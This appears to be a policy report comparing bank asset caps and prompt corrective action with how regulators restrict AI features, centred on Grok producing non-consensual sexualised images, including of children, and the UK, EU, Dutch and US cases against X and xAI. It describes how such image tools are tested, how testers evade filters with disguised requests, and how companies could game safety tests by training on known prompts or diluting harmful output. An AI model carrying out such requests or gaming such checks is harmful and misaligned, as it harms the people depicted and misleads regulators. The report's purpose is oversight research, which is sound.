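American bank regulators can stop a bank from growing until it has fixed its problems, which avoids having to value the bank's gain. The bank keeps its existing customers and products in the meantime. The law specifies when regulators must impose such a limit on a bank that is short of capital, but they have far more choice when a bank has mistreated customers or lost control of its staff.

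### Automatic triggers for weak banks

Capital is roughly what a bank's owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 5 can lose 5 and still repay its depositors and other lenders. If it loses much more, the government's deposit insurance fund has to cover most customers.

During the banking crisis of the 1980s, regulators often left weak banks alone. GAO's *Bank Supervision*, a review from 1991, found that they should have acted more forcefully in 37 of 72 cases. GAO recommended a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices. Congress passed a law later that year, but tied its main tripwires to capital. Under this system, called prompt corrective action, regulators sort banks into five categories and must take harsher measures as capital falls. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the thresholds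 that applied during the 2008 financial crisis:

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | Must file a plan to restore capital; limits on growth, new branches and new lines of business |
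| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Further measures, such as replacing managers or making the bank sell shares |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Tier 1 is the most reliable kind of capital, mainly shareholders' money. The first two ratios compare capital with assets weighted by risk, so that a government bond counts for less than a business loan. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with all assets at full value. A bank that misses any one threshold falls into a lower category. For example, a bank with ratios of 9%, 6% and 3.5% is undercapitalised because its leverage ratio is too low. Regulators raised the Tier 1 thresholds in 2015 and added another ratio.

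The limits on growth begin well before closure, and the regulator does not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

### Whether the triggers reduced delay

The financial crisis was the first serious test of the triggers. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without first reaching a trigger. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, losses were one to three percentage points lower where the triggers had applied, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

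The main problem was that capital falls late, because borrowers stop paying before the bank records the loss. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2% of assets at the banks that later failed and 1% at healthy ones. Regulators had usually noticed the trouble. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, more than four in five had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But the law did not force regulators to act until capital fell, and they often didn't act before then.

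Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a report from the agency's inspector general, likewise found that regulators had applied the triggers properly but that capital was a poor early warning. *Fixing prompt corrective action* argues that failed banks caused a higher average loss rate after the reform than before it. That comparison is a little unfair, since few earlier downturns were as severe. The paper's proposed trigger, based on bad loans, addresses the delay more directly.

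Some evidence favours acting early. In a separate review of credit unions, GAO found that those that survived were more likely to have faced corrective action before their capital fell very low, but they may also have been easier to save. Regulators told GAO that the triggers helped them close banks despite political pressure, and that many banks held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, a deterrent effect that would not show up in a count of failed banks.

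The triggers probably reduced delay at the end of a bank's decline, when the 90-day rule applied, but did little to reduce it in the months before. For an AI feature, delay in those early months would matter most.

### Discretion over misconduct

When the problem is conduct, examiners usually begin with private criticism. They can then ask for a written commitment or an agreement with the bank's board, which also stays private and carries no sanction. Next, regulators can issue public orders, impose fines and remove managers. An order can limit the bank's growth. The most severe remedies are ending the bank's deposit insurance and revoking its charter, or licence to operate, but regulators very rarely do either to a working bank.

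Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, shows how slowly regulators can escalate. Its assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33% at similar banks. The US Federal Reserve identified problems at the bank as early as 2018 but never issued an enforcement action. The bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for moving from criticism to enforcement.

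GAO asked Congress to add triggers other than capital, such as poor management or heavy exposure to one kind of loan. Congress had not done so by February 2026, and in August the Federal Reserve told GAO that it was still evaluating its procedures. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed in October 2025 to limit formal criticism to breaches of banking law and practices that could seriously damage a bank's finances. The proposal would leave examiners less room to act on weak management before it causes a loss.

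### The Wells Fargo asset cap

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, largely to meet sales quotas. After other scandals, the Federal Reserve barred the bank on 2 February 2018 from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) announced the cap and blamed a strategy that put growth ahead of managing risks. Four of the bank's directors had to leave, but it could still take deposits and make loans.

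The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) applied its cap to Wells Fargo's average assets over two quarters, so a brief spike would not necessarily breach it. To have the cap lifted, the bank had to write plans for better board oversight and risk management, get them approved, carry them out and pass a review by outside experts. The plans were due within 60 days and the review by 30 September 2018. To end the rest of the order, the bank needed a second outside review of whether the improvements had lasted.

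Few people expected the cap to last. Wells Fargo estimated that it would reduce that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million, according to *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*. Its executives thought they could finish the work in about a year. But Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) reported that the Federal Reserve rejected their first plan and was still waiting for a new one in August 2020. The two sides spent months agreeing on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a plan. The bank had thousands of procedures to check. Some of the problems were very basic. Levitt, in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, describes a branch manager who followed up a customer's complaint and found a pile of unopened deposit bags in a closet.

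The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it.

#### What it cost

Estimates of the cost assume that, without the asset cap, Wells Fargo would have grown as fast as its rivals and earned its usual profit on the extra assets. Bloomberg put the lost profit at about $4 billion by August 2020, and Bloomberg's *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025) raised the figure to about $39 billion by the time the cap ended. Refinitiv (2023) estimated $6.5 billion, but this seems to be the loss for a single year, because it applied an annual return of 1% to the forgone assets.

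Nobody can know how fast Wells Fargo would have grown without the asset cap. In December 2023 its chief executive, Charlie Scharf, said that the cap was "not a material limitation" at the time because loan demand was weak, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*. But the estimates leave out what the bank spent on repairs. Its deposits were $1.34 trillion in March 2025, about the same as six years earlier, while JPMorgan Chase's had grown by 56%, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo*.

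Even if the cap's true cost was half of Bloomberg's figure, it was far more than the roughly $5 billion that Wells Fargo paid in penalties and compensation over the unauthorised accounts. The cap also became more expensive over time. The bank forecast a cost of a few hundred million dollars in the first year, while Bloomberg estimated an average of about $5 billion a year over the whole period. A growth limit can therefore work like a periodic penalty that rises without the authority having to calculate or collect anything.

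The cap also hurt Wells Fargo's customers. In early 2018, the bank pushed out $15 billion of other financial institutions' deposits to make room for other business. When the pandemic began, it calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion in emergency loans to small businesses before reaching the cap. The Federal Reserve then exempted those loans, but by the time the loan program's first $349 billion ran out, Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million of it.

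#### What changed at the bank

Wells Fargo hired thousands of people to oversee risks, and panels scored executives on whether each repair was good enough. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor appointed by President Biden, credited the bank's managers, its board and "strict supervision" for the result, and said all three would have to continue (Barr, 2025, *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*).

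But progress was uneven. Regulators fined Wells Fargo $250 million in 2021 over continued problems in its mortgage business, and the bank agreed to a $3.7 billion settlement in 2022, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* Capping a bank's size also doesn't limit its risks. Wells Fargo's total assets fell in 2018, but its risk-weighted assets rose from 64.6% to 65.8% of the total, according to *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo*.

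Politics may have influenced when the cap was lifted. Seven other enforcement actions against Wells Fargo ended in less than five months of 2025, after President Trump returned to office. In a public letter, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee called lifting the cap "embarrassing and unwarranted" and asked the Federal Reserve to reverse it. But the bank had passed an outside review, and Barr's support makes a purely political explanation less likely. The Federal Reserve ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026, after the second review. By then the bank's assets had reached $2.08 trillion, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*.

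An earlier and smaller restriction had worked much faster. In 2016 regulators twice rejected Wells Fargo's plan for winding itself down in an emergency, then barred it from setting up international units and making certain acquisitions. The bank produced an acceptable plan within months. Fixing the plan was a much narrower task than rebuilding an entire bank's controls, and in that respect it was more like repairing one AI feature.

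Other banks noticed the cap. In October 2024 Citigroup's chief executive gave a vague answer when an analyst asked whether the bank was under a secret asset cap. Levitt reports that its shares had fallen 5% by the time she denied it. The drop is good evidence that investors feared the remedy, but it doesn't show that any bank behaved better because of it.

### The narrower cap on TD Bank

In October 2024, the OCC capped the combined assets of two American retail banking subsidiaries of Canada's TD Bank, which had pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences. The limit was their total on 30 September, $434 billion. The cap did not apply to TD's securities business or its operations outside the United States. TD Bank Group (2024) said that the American banks would also face stricter approval for new products, services, markets and branches.

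The cap came with a $450 million fine from the OCC, part of about $3.09 billion in penalties from several agencies. The fines punished past offences, while the cap gave TD a reason to repair its controls quickly. The cap lasts until the two banks have complied with every article of the order that requires action, although the OCC can suspend it in unusual circumstances, according to Compliance Podcast Network's *TD Bank*. If the banks miss their deadline, the OCC can make them shrink by up to 7%, and can do so again for each further year of delay.

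TD had some warning that its growth might be restricted. In January 2023 the OCC's acting head, Michael Hsu, said publicly that the agency would "actively consider imposing growth restrictions" on banks that left known problems unfixed. American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay* treats the TD case as Hsu carrying out that threat.

The TD order is a better model for a large platform than the Wells Fargo one because it applies to the part of the group where the problem arose and controls new products as well as size. An authority acting against Grok could similarly restrict the AI features of xAI and X without limiting how many people can post.

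### The proposal to pause Meta's launches

The nearest precedent in technology is the FTC's proposal in May 2023 to stop Meta from releasing new or modified products, services or features. The ban would last until an independent assessor confirmed in writing that Meta's privacy programme complied fully and had no material gaps (WSGR Data Advisor, *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices*, 2023). The assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the programme, and the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply with the privacy order that had accompanied its $5 billion fine. The FTC also wanted to stop Meta from making money from the data of people under 18.

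In a statement quoted in AppleInsider's *FTC wants Facebook to stop rolling out new services*, Meta accused the FTC of usurping Congress's power to set rules for the whole industry and of singling out one American company while leaving TikTok alone. Meta also said it had itself reported and quickly fixed the coding errors the FTC cited, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Supporters of the proposal replied that gentler measures had already failed. EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, from a group of privacy advocates, called even the record fine and the 2020 order ineffective.

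The complaint about being singled out is weak, because the FTC was accusing Meta of breaking an order that Meta had accepted. Critics had a better argument that the pause was too broad. It covered modified features as well as new ones, so a gap in one part of the privacy programme could have held up an unrelated improvement to Messenger, or even a security fix. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023) objected that the assessor would become "the master of all new launches". The Wells Fargo order avoided this problem by having outside experts review the work and leaving the decision to the regulator.

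Meta sued to stop the proceeding, but federal courts declined to halt it during the lawsuit. The company filed a 179-page response with the FTC in April 2024. By early December 2026, no public report showed that the FTC had adopted the pause, so nobody knows whether it would have changed Meta's conduct. A remedy that takes more than three and a half years to impose is also unlikely to deter a company that expects a feature to earn most of its money in the first few months.

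### What to freeze

An authority could stop an embedded AI feature from adding users or expanding to new regions, or stop the platform from launching more AI features. These limits don't take away anything people already use, so the authority can threaten them more credibly than a ban on the whole app. But because existing use continues, the authority would still need to suspend a dangerous function to stop harm that is already happening.

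A freeze on new users has to apply to new users of the feature, not just new users of the platform. X already had so many account holders when Grok's image editor arrived that closing X to newcomers would hardly have slowed the surge. Barring anyone who had not yet used the editor would have slowed it more, but existing users of the editor could still have made more pictures, so the authority might also have had to cap the total number of pictures.

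A freeze on launches in new regions is simple to check, but it works only if the company has not yet launched everywhere. It could have contained TikTok Lite's rewards programme, which was still limited to two EU countries, but it would have made little difference to Grok, which was already available in most of the world.

A ban on further AI launches would probably deter companies most. Wells Fargo's losses under its asset cap took years to build up, but AI companies compete through frequent releases and could lose customers within weeks. A banned company would have a strong reason to repair the unsafe feature quickly, but also a reason to present a new function as a small update to an old one. The order should therefore define a launch by what it newly allows people to do. Safety repairs and security fixes should be exempt.

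The freeze would inconvenience people waiting for a harmless product, and some of them might move to a rival with weaker safeguards. These drawbacks are a reason to set an early date for review, but they don't justify lifting the freeze before the company has fixed the problem. Otherwise, the company could wait out the freeze instead of fixing anything.

### A trigger to replace the capital ratio

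The rate at which a feature carries out requests it should refuse would be a better trigger than counts of complaints or victims, which, like capital, change only after the damage has begun. An outside tester could measure this rate by sending the feature a set of such requests and counting how many it carries out. Grok was already complying with requests to undress women in May 2025, so such a test could have given warning months before the image editor launched.

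The thresholds below are invented, but they show how a ladder of this kind might work:

| Forbidden test requests that the feature carries out | Automatic consequence |
|---|---|
| 0.1% or fewer | None |
| More than 0.1%, up to 1% | A repair plan and no new regions |
| More than 1%, up to 5% | Also no new users and no further AI launches |
| More than 5% | Suspension until the feature passes |

The thresholds would have to depend on the harm. A single repeatable failure that produces sexual images of children might justify suspension, while a clumsy insult might justify no remedy at all.

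The size of the test matters too. Suppose a feature's true failure rate is 0.8%, below the 1% line. In a test of 1,000 requests, it would still exceed the line by chance about 18% of the time. A worse feature, with a true rate of 1.5%, would pass about 12% of the time. With 10,000 requests, the chance of wrongly freezing the better feature falls to about 1%, and the worse one would almost never pass. Automated testing makes the larger sample practical for many features, but people would still have to check doubtful results.

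Companies would try to stay just under the threshold that triggers restrictions. American banks cluster slightly below the asset sizes at which stricter rules begin, and an AI company has more ways to adjust its figures. It could train its filter on the known test questions, or split one feature into several so that each looks safer. If the threshold were based on the share of harmful pictures among everything the feature produced, the company could lower that share by adding harmless ones. A tool that made 10,000 harmful pictures out of a million would have a rate of 1%. Automatically generating another million harmless decorative backgrounds would halve the rate, but the number of harmful pictures would stay the same.

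Fresh, secret test requests would make the first trick harder, and counting harmful pictures as well as measuring their share would expose the dilution. Rapid growth could be a second trigger, since it was a warning sign at Silicon Valley Bank and in the Grok case. It should prompt an immediate test rather than a freeze, because a feature can also become popular for good reasons.

Bank regulators can also guard against gaming by treating a bank as if it were in a lower capital category when they find an unsafe practice that its capital ratios don't reflect. They must first give the bank notice and an opportunity for a hearing. An AI regulator would need a similar power. The banking record suggests that this power should only supplement the automatic triggers, because regulators who could have acted early on their own judgement often waited.

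## How cases move from warning to penalty under platform law

The main online platform laws in the UK and EU, the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act, have no automatic triggers like those for weak banks. Under both laws, the regulator decides when a case moves to the next step, and neither sets a deadline for finishing an investigation.

### The steps in Britain and the EU

| Stage | UK Online Safety Act | EU Digital Services Act |
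|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Ofcom sends legally binding information requests | The European Commission requests information and can inspect premises |
| Formal opening | Ofcom opens an investigation | The Commission opens formal proceedings |
| Provisional view | Ofcom issues a provisional notice of contravention | The Commission issues preliminary findings |
| Company's defence | The company replies to the notice | The company sees the Commission's file and replies in writing; the Commission consults a board of national regulators |
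| Final decision | Ofcom decides whether the company broke the law, what it must change and whether to fine it | The Commission accepts binding promises (commitments) or issues a non-compliance decision, usually with a fine |
| Afterwards | Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers or internet providers to cut off the service | Under "enhanced supervision", the company submits a plan for correcting the breach and the Commission monitors it |
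| Appeal | Upper Tribunal | EU General Court |

Ofcom and the Commission each investigate and decide cases themselves, so they can fine a company without first going to court. Ofcom needs a court only for the last step in its enforcement process.

The largest platforms come under enhanced supervision when they breach the special duties that apply to them. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). It had fined X seven months earlier for breaching transparency rules.

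Ofcom also accepts promises, though British law gives them no special force. In May 2026 X promised to meet targets for reviewing reports of illegal hate and terrorist content, and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year (Ofcom, 2026). If X broke these promises, Ofcom would still have to prove a breach of the Act, whereas the Commission can fine a company simply for breaking a binding commitment.

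### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X about Grok on 5 January 2026 and opened its investigation a week later. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the public and the victims would "not accept any delay", according to Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*. The following week, Ofcom (2026) sent X its first binding information requests.

On 17 February Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok with accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the tests as planned for February and March.

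The duties under investigation concern X's systems, so finding illegal pictures on X is not enough to prove a breach. Ofcom has to examine whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate steps to keep people in the UK from encountering it, and took it down swiftly. Until 6 February, it was legal to create or request an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, though sharing one was already illegal.

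On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, saying this would help the case progress efficiently. It set aside whether X had protected children from pornography, because X had closed the gap in its age checks. That gap had little to do with Grok. Ofcom made no finding on it and may return to it, but for now X faces no penalty for a problem it fixed only after the regulator found it. This approach gets problems fixed quickly but does little to deter future breaches.

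Ofcom had still not issued a provisional notice, but it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

### X's missing risk assessment

On 26 January, the Commission opened a case on whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report on their risks every year, and X's reports left out Grok. The Act also requires them to assess their risks before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks, so the Commission has to examine whether X did this for Grok.

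The reports did discuss child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle found that X called it a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". The reports' discussion of protecting minors was mostly about age checks and children's access to X. Much less of it was about children who might appear in the pictures, who need not have an account.

X could argue that it had no duty to assess Grok because a separate company, xAI, runs it as a separate service. This argument is stronger for the standalone app than for Grok's public account, which posted pictures directly into conversations on X. But the Act covers a platform's "related systems" as well as the service itself, along with risks from how people use the platform. X therefore had to consider the risk that people would post sexual deepfakes on X, whichever tool they used to make them. The dispute matters more for the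 remedy, because the Commission can require X to make Grok safer if Grok is part of X's service or a related system. Otherwise, X might only have to stop the pictures from spreading.

Vergnolle wants the Commission to define "related system" clearly, so that platforms cannot choose to leave out integrated services. A ruling on this would affect every large platform with a built-in chatbot.

A recent case against Meta suggests how the Commission might argue. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had covered the risk in its reports, but the Commission thought the company had not properly assessed particular tactics, such as AI-generated videos of public figures recommending investments. It also criticised Meta for learning too little from four years of reports.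 If the Commission wins the argument about scope, it should find it easier to prove that a platform left a feature out completely than that it assessed one badly.

By early December there were no public reports of preliminary findings in the Grok case.

### Federal and state action in the United States

No American regulator has general power over the design of social media platforms, and the FTC can usually seek a fine only after a company has broken an earlier order.

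The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic AI-made one. The Act's 48-hour removal rule for these images, which the FTC enforces, took effect on 19 May 2026. It also requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

The removal procedure is much faster than anything in the European or British law, because nobody has to investigate the company first. But it removes pictures one at a time, after they are published. At the rate CCDH estimated for January, Grok would have posted about 547,000 more sexualised images within the 48 hours allowed for X to remove the first one. Many of those would not have qualified for removal, because the Act covers nudity and sexual conduct but not pictures of people in bikinis.

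State attorneys general fill some of the gap with consumer protection and privacy laws. They can demand documents, negotiate or sue whenever they think they have a case, without giving the company provisional findings first. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that California opened an inquiry soon after Ofcom did. A group of attorneys general sent xAI demands the same month, and Virginia sued in November. A judge or jury still has to decide whether the company broke the law, so an early lawsuit may not bring an early remedy. Companies also face different rules in different states, but if one attorney general loses interest or comes under political pressure, another can carry on.

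### How long the cases have taken

| Case | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch court, Grok | Application to order | 35 days |
| Commission, TikTok Lite rewards | Opening to binding commitments | 105 days |
| Commission, X's transparency breaches | Opening to preliminary findings | 207 days |
| Commission, X's transparency breaches | Opening to fine | 718 days |
| Ofcom, X and Grok | Opening to the October update, with no provisional notice | 275 days |
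| Commission, X and Grok | Opening to 3 December 2026, with the case still pending | 311 days |
| Commission, Meta's scam advertisements | Opening to preliminary findings | About 31 months |

The Dutch figure makes the court look a little better than it should. Offlimits had collected its evidence before it applied and sought only an urgent order to stop, while the regulators are trying to prove a breach that could lead to a very large fine. A fairer comparison is with interim measures, which the Commission was ready to impose on TikTok Lite within days. The Commission could have proposed such measures for Grok in January, but there are no public reports that it did. X's announced limits on the feature may have made the matter look less urgent.

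### What causes the delay

The right to a defence can't directly explain the delay over Grok so far, because a company's right to reply to the findings begins when the regulator issues them, and neither regulator is known to have reached that point. It may have an indirect effect, since investigators who expect a well-funded challenge will collect more evidence before they commit themselves. In the Commission's earlier case against X, the stage after the preliminary findings took 511 of the 718 days, so most of the wait for a penalty over Grok may still be ahead.

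The evidence regulators need is a better explanation. The pictures were public, but the regulators also need to know what X's managers understood about the risks, which safeguards they considered and how well those worked at different times. X changed the safeguards several times in January alone. Offlimits avoided most of this work because it only had to raise reasonable doubt about whether Grok could still make the pictures.

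Staffing probably matters too. By January 2026 Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms in under a year and issued six fines, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. The European Commission's caseload moves slowly. It opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, partly over how the app's recommendations can draw people into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos, and published its preliminary findings on that point in November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Long queues suggest that there are too few investigators, but the cases could also be difficult or badly managed.

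Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the American government to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the US State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Act, and four campaigners, including the head of CCDH. Officials would have good reason to hesitate before acting against Musk again.

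It's hard to see pressure from Washington in the timing, though. The Commission issued its findings against Meta, another American company, on 3 December 2026. The Grok case has so far run for about a third of the time the Meta case took to reach that stage. Politics may be slowing the Grok case, or may affect the eventual fine more than the date, but regulators were slow even when Washington wasn't threatening them. Their pace seems to depend more on what they have to prove and the lack of a deadline.

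### The case for a slower procedure

Ofcom defends its pace by saying that a fair process ensures decisions are "robust, effective, and that they stick". If a court overturned a hurried decision, Ofcom would have to start again, and other platforms would be more willing to contest its decisions. This is a real risk in the Grok case, because nobody has yet settled how far platforms' existing duties extend to a chatbot owned by a related company. A careful ruling on that question could be useful for years.

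The threat of a fine can also harm a platform's users, who are not party to the proceedings. A platform that fears a quick and badly reasoned fine may remove lawful posts to protect itself.

These are good reasons to take time over a fine, but much weaker reasons to leave a dangerous function running in the meantime. A regulator can order a temporary restriction early and decide on punishment later. Legislators could also set a deadline for provisional findings without shortening the time a company has to reply. Seven months would be demanding but possible, since the Commission managed it in its first case against X. A regulator short of staff might drop difficult allegations to meet the deadline, so it should be able to extend the period if it publishes its reasons.

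### What the EU nudification ban changes

European legislators moved faster than either regulator. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that Parliament voted for the ban on 16 June. The ban, an amendment to the AI Act, began to apply on 2 December.

The ban lets regulators look at the tool itself, whereas in the existing cases they have to prove that X managed its risks badly. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' explanation, which guides the courts but does not bind them. A developer may not put a system on the EU market if it is intended to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer has no reasonable and adequate safeguards.

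A general-purpose image editor like Grok's would normally fall under the second of these tests. An authority would have to show that people could repeatedly get the forbidden result, that xAI could have foreseen it, and that xAI's safeguards were inadequate. It would not have to prove that xAI wanted the images, estimate how many there were, or settle whether Grok belongs to X. It could also act against Grok's standalone app. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* notes that the Digital Services Act covers AI tools built into large platforms but not separate nudification apps.

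Most of the argument will probably be about the safeguards. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, so one failure is not automatically a breach, whereas it would be under the Amsterdam order. But a developer must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report, including ways round its filters. Rival products will be important evidence. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said that most AI providers already had such protections. *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, the Tech Policy Press article that quotes her, added that Grok was still producing sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

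The ban is narrower for companies that only use somebody else's AI system. They break it only if they deliberately use the system to make the forbidden material, so accidental results don't count. If X counted as a user of Grok rather than one of its providers, an authority would find it hard to prove a breach and would have to rely on X's duties under the Digital Services Act instead.

The ban covers pictures of adults only if they realistically show intimate parts of the body or sexually explicit activity. It does not cover partial nudity that shows neither, so many of January's bikini pictures would have been lawful under this rule, although they may still have broken data protection law. The Amsterdam order goes further and forbids sexual images of "partially undressed" people.

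National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and fines can reach the highest level in the AI Act. People and organisations can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Foundations like Offlimits may benefit most, because they could combine a fast court procedure with a rule written for the purpose. The authorities may take longer. Earlier in 2026, most member states still lacked the necessary enforcement arrangements, and the Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on its guidelines for applying the ban.

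On the first day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

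## Testing whether a feature is fixed, and lifting restrictions

Anyone can check whether a nudification website is still online by visiting it. Checking whether an image editor inside a larger app complies with an order is harder, because the editor may block a request nine times and fulfil it the tenth. An authority can send test requests, inspect the company's logs, appoint an independent assessor or rely on complaints.

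### What each kind of check misses

Testers can pose as ordinary users without the company's cooperation. They request output that the order forbids and record the result, but they find only the failures they think to look for. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) described a failure that a test using only photographs of women would have missed. Testers also have to try every way of reaching the feature, including Grok's own app and website.

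The company's logs show what real users ask for, including wordings testers might not think of. A reviewer could draw a random sample of pictures from the logs and count the forbidden ones. But if the company sorts the pictures with the same software that filters requests, it will probably miss whatever it let through the first time. Logs also contain people's private requests, so reviewers should see no more than they need.

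Logs also don't record where a picture went. In January the Internet Watch Foundation, which identifies child sexual abuse material for the British police, found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13, allegedly made with Grok, on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach with special software. According to Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026), the foundation had not found any Grok images on X that were as clearly illegal, so a search of X alone would have missed the ones on the dark web.

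An independent assessor can examine the logs, the filters and a new model before its release. But the assessor's report covers only one version, which the company may replace the following week. An assessor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason not to find too many problems. The authority could avoid this by choosing the assessor itself and billing the company.

Complaints cost little to collect and can reveal a new way round a filter, but they arrive after the harm, and people can't complain about pictures they don't know exist. Specialist groups can supply some of the missing evidence. Ofcom reviewed evidence from several of them, including Tell MAMA and the Community Security Trust, when it examined illegal hate and terrorist content on social media.

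### The evidence dispute in Amsterdam

On 6 March 2026, lawyers for xAI and X wrote to Offlimits that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could make intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. At a meeting three days later, Offlimits said its tests had shown otherwise but gave no details. The lawyers wrote again that day to ask for the account and tool used, the exact prompts, the dates and the results.

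After the meeting, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a man and got back a video of him undressing. It also generated pictures of a fictional girl whom it described as about 14. It sent the lawyers examples on 11 March, the day before the hearing, and told them that such material was still easy to make with a free or paid account.

The companies replied that they had repeated the prompts and that Grok within X had refused them. The Amsterdam District Court did not think this removed the doubt. A refusal on a second attempt is weak evidence because image generators usually involve some randomness, so a filter that stops a request nine times in ten will probably stop a single retry. The companies may also have blocked that wording in the meantime. And a refusal within X is no evidence about the standalone app.

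The lawyers' request for details was partly reasonable, because engineers can't easily repair a failure they can't reproduce, and the companies had only a day to study the examples. But a company that has every prompt can block those wordings without fixing the underlying weakness. If it also knows which account the testers used, it can recognise the next test. Testers could hand over the prompts that worked and keep a second set secret for the retest. A neutral expert could also have run the disputed prompts twenty times on each route, which would have given the judge much better evidence than one success and one refusal.

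The companies had even less evidence about sexual images of children, because they had not tested prompts that gave a child's age, which they had treated as forbidden.

### Who may test for illegal images

Testing the filters was legally difficult for the companies because in many countries it is a crime to make or possess a sexual image of a child, including a realistic AI-made one, and testing a filter is not a general defence. In November 2025 the British government announced a change in the law to let authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce such images. American federal law has had no equivalent general exception.

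Without such permission, a company can send forbidden requests to its input filter with the image generator disconnected, so that no picture results. This tests the filter, but not what the model would do with a disguised request that got past it. Testers can use the same disguises in requests involving photographs of consenting adults, since a trick that defeats one safeguard may defeat another.

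Child-protection organisations can also look for existing images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified 65 cases in which Grok had made sexualised or exploitative images of children before X tightened its limits, according to PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*. In some cases, Grok had altered photographs of known abuse victims. Between January and June, the New York Times found more than 75 images on X that had already been flagged as abuse material. The newspaper's finding concerns X's ability to remove known images, not whether Grok can make new ones.

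Consent makes it easier to test with pictures of adults, but if testers use photographs of themselves, the company can argue that nobody in the picture objected. The Amsterdam judge avoided this problem by considering whether Grok had checked for consent before it made the video.

### Tests of Grok by journalists

Reuters counted real requests on X in early January, before the main restrictions. It found at least 21 cases in which Grok fully complied with users who wanted women in revealing clothes, according to Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*. The Guardian's test videos of clothed women stripping to bikinis followed in mid-January.

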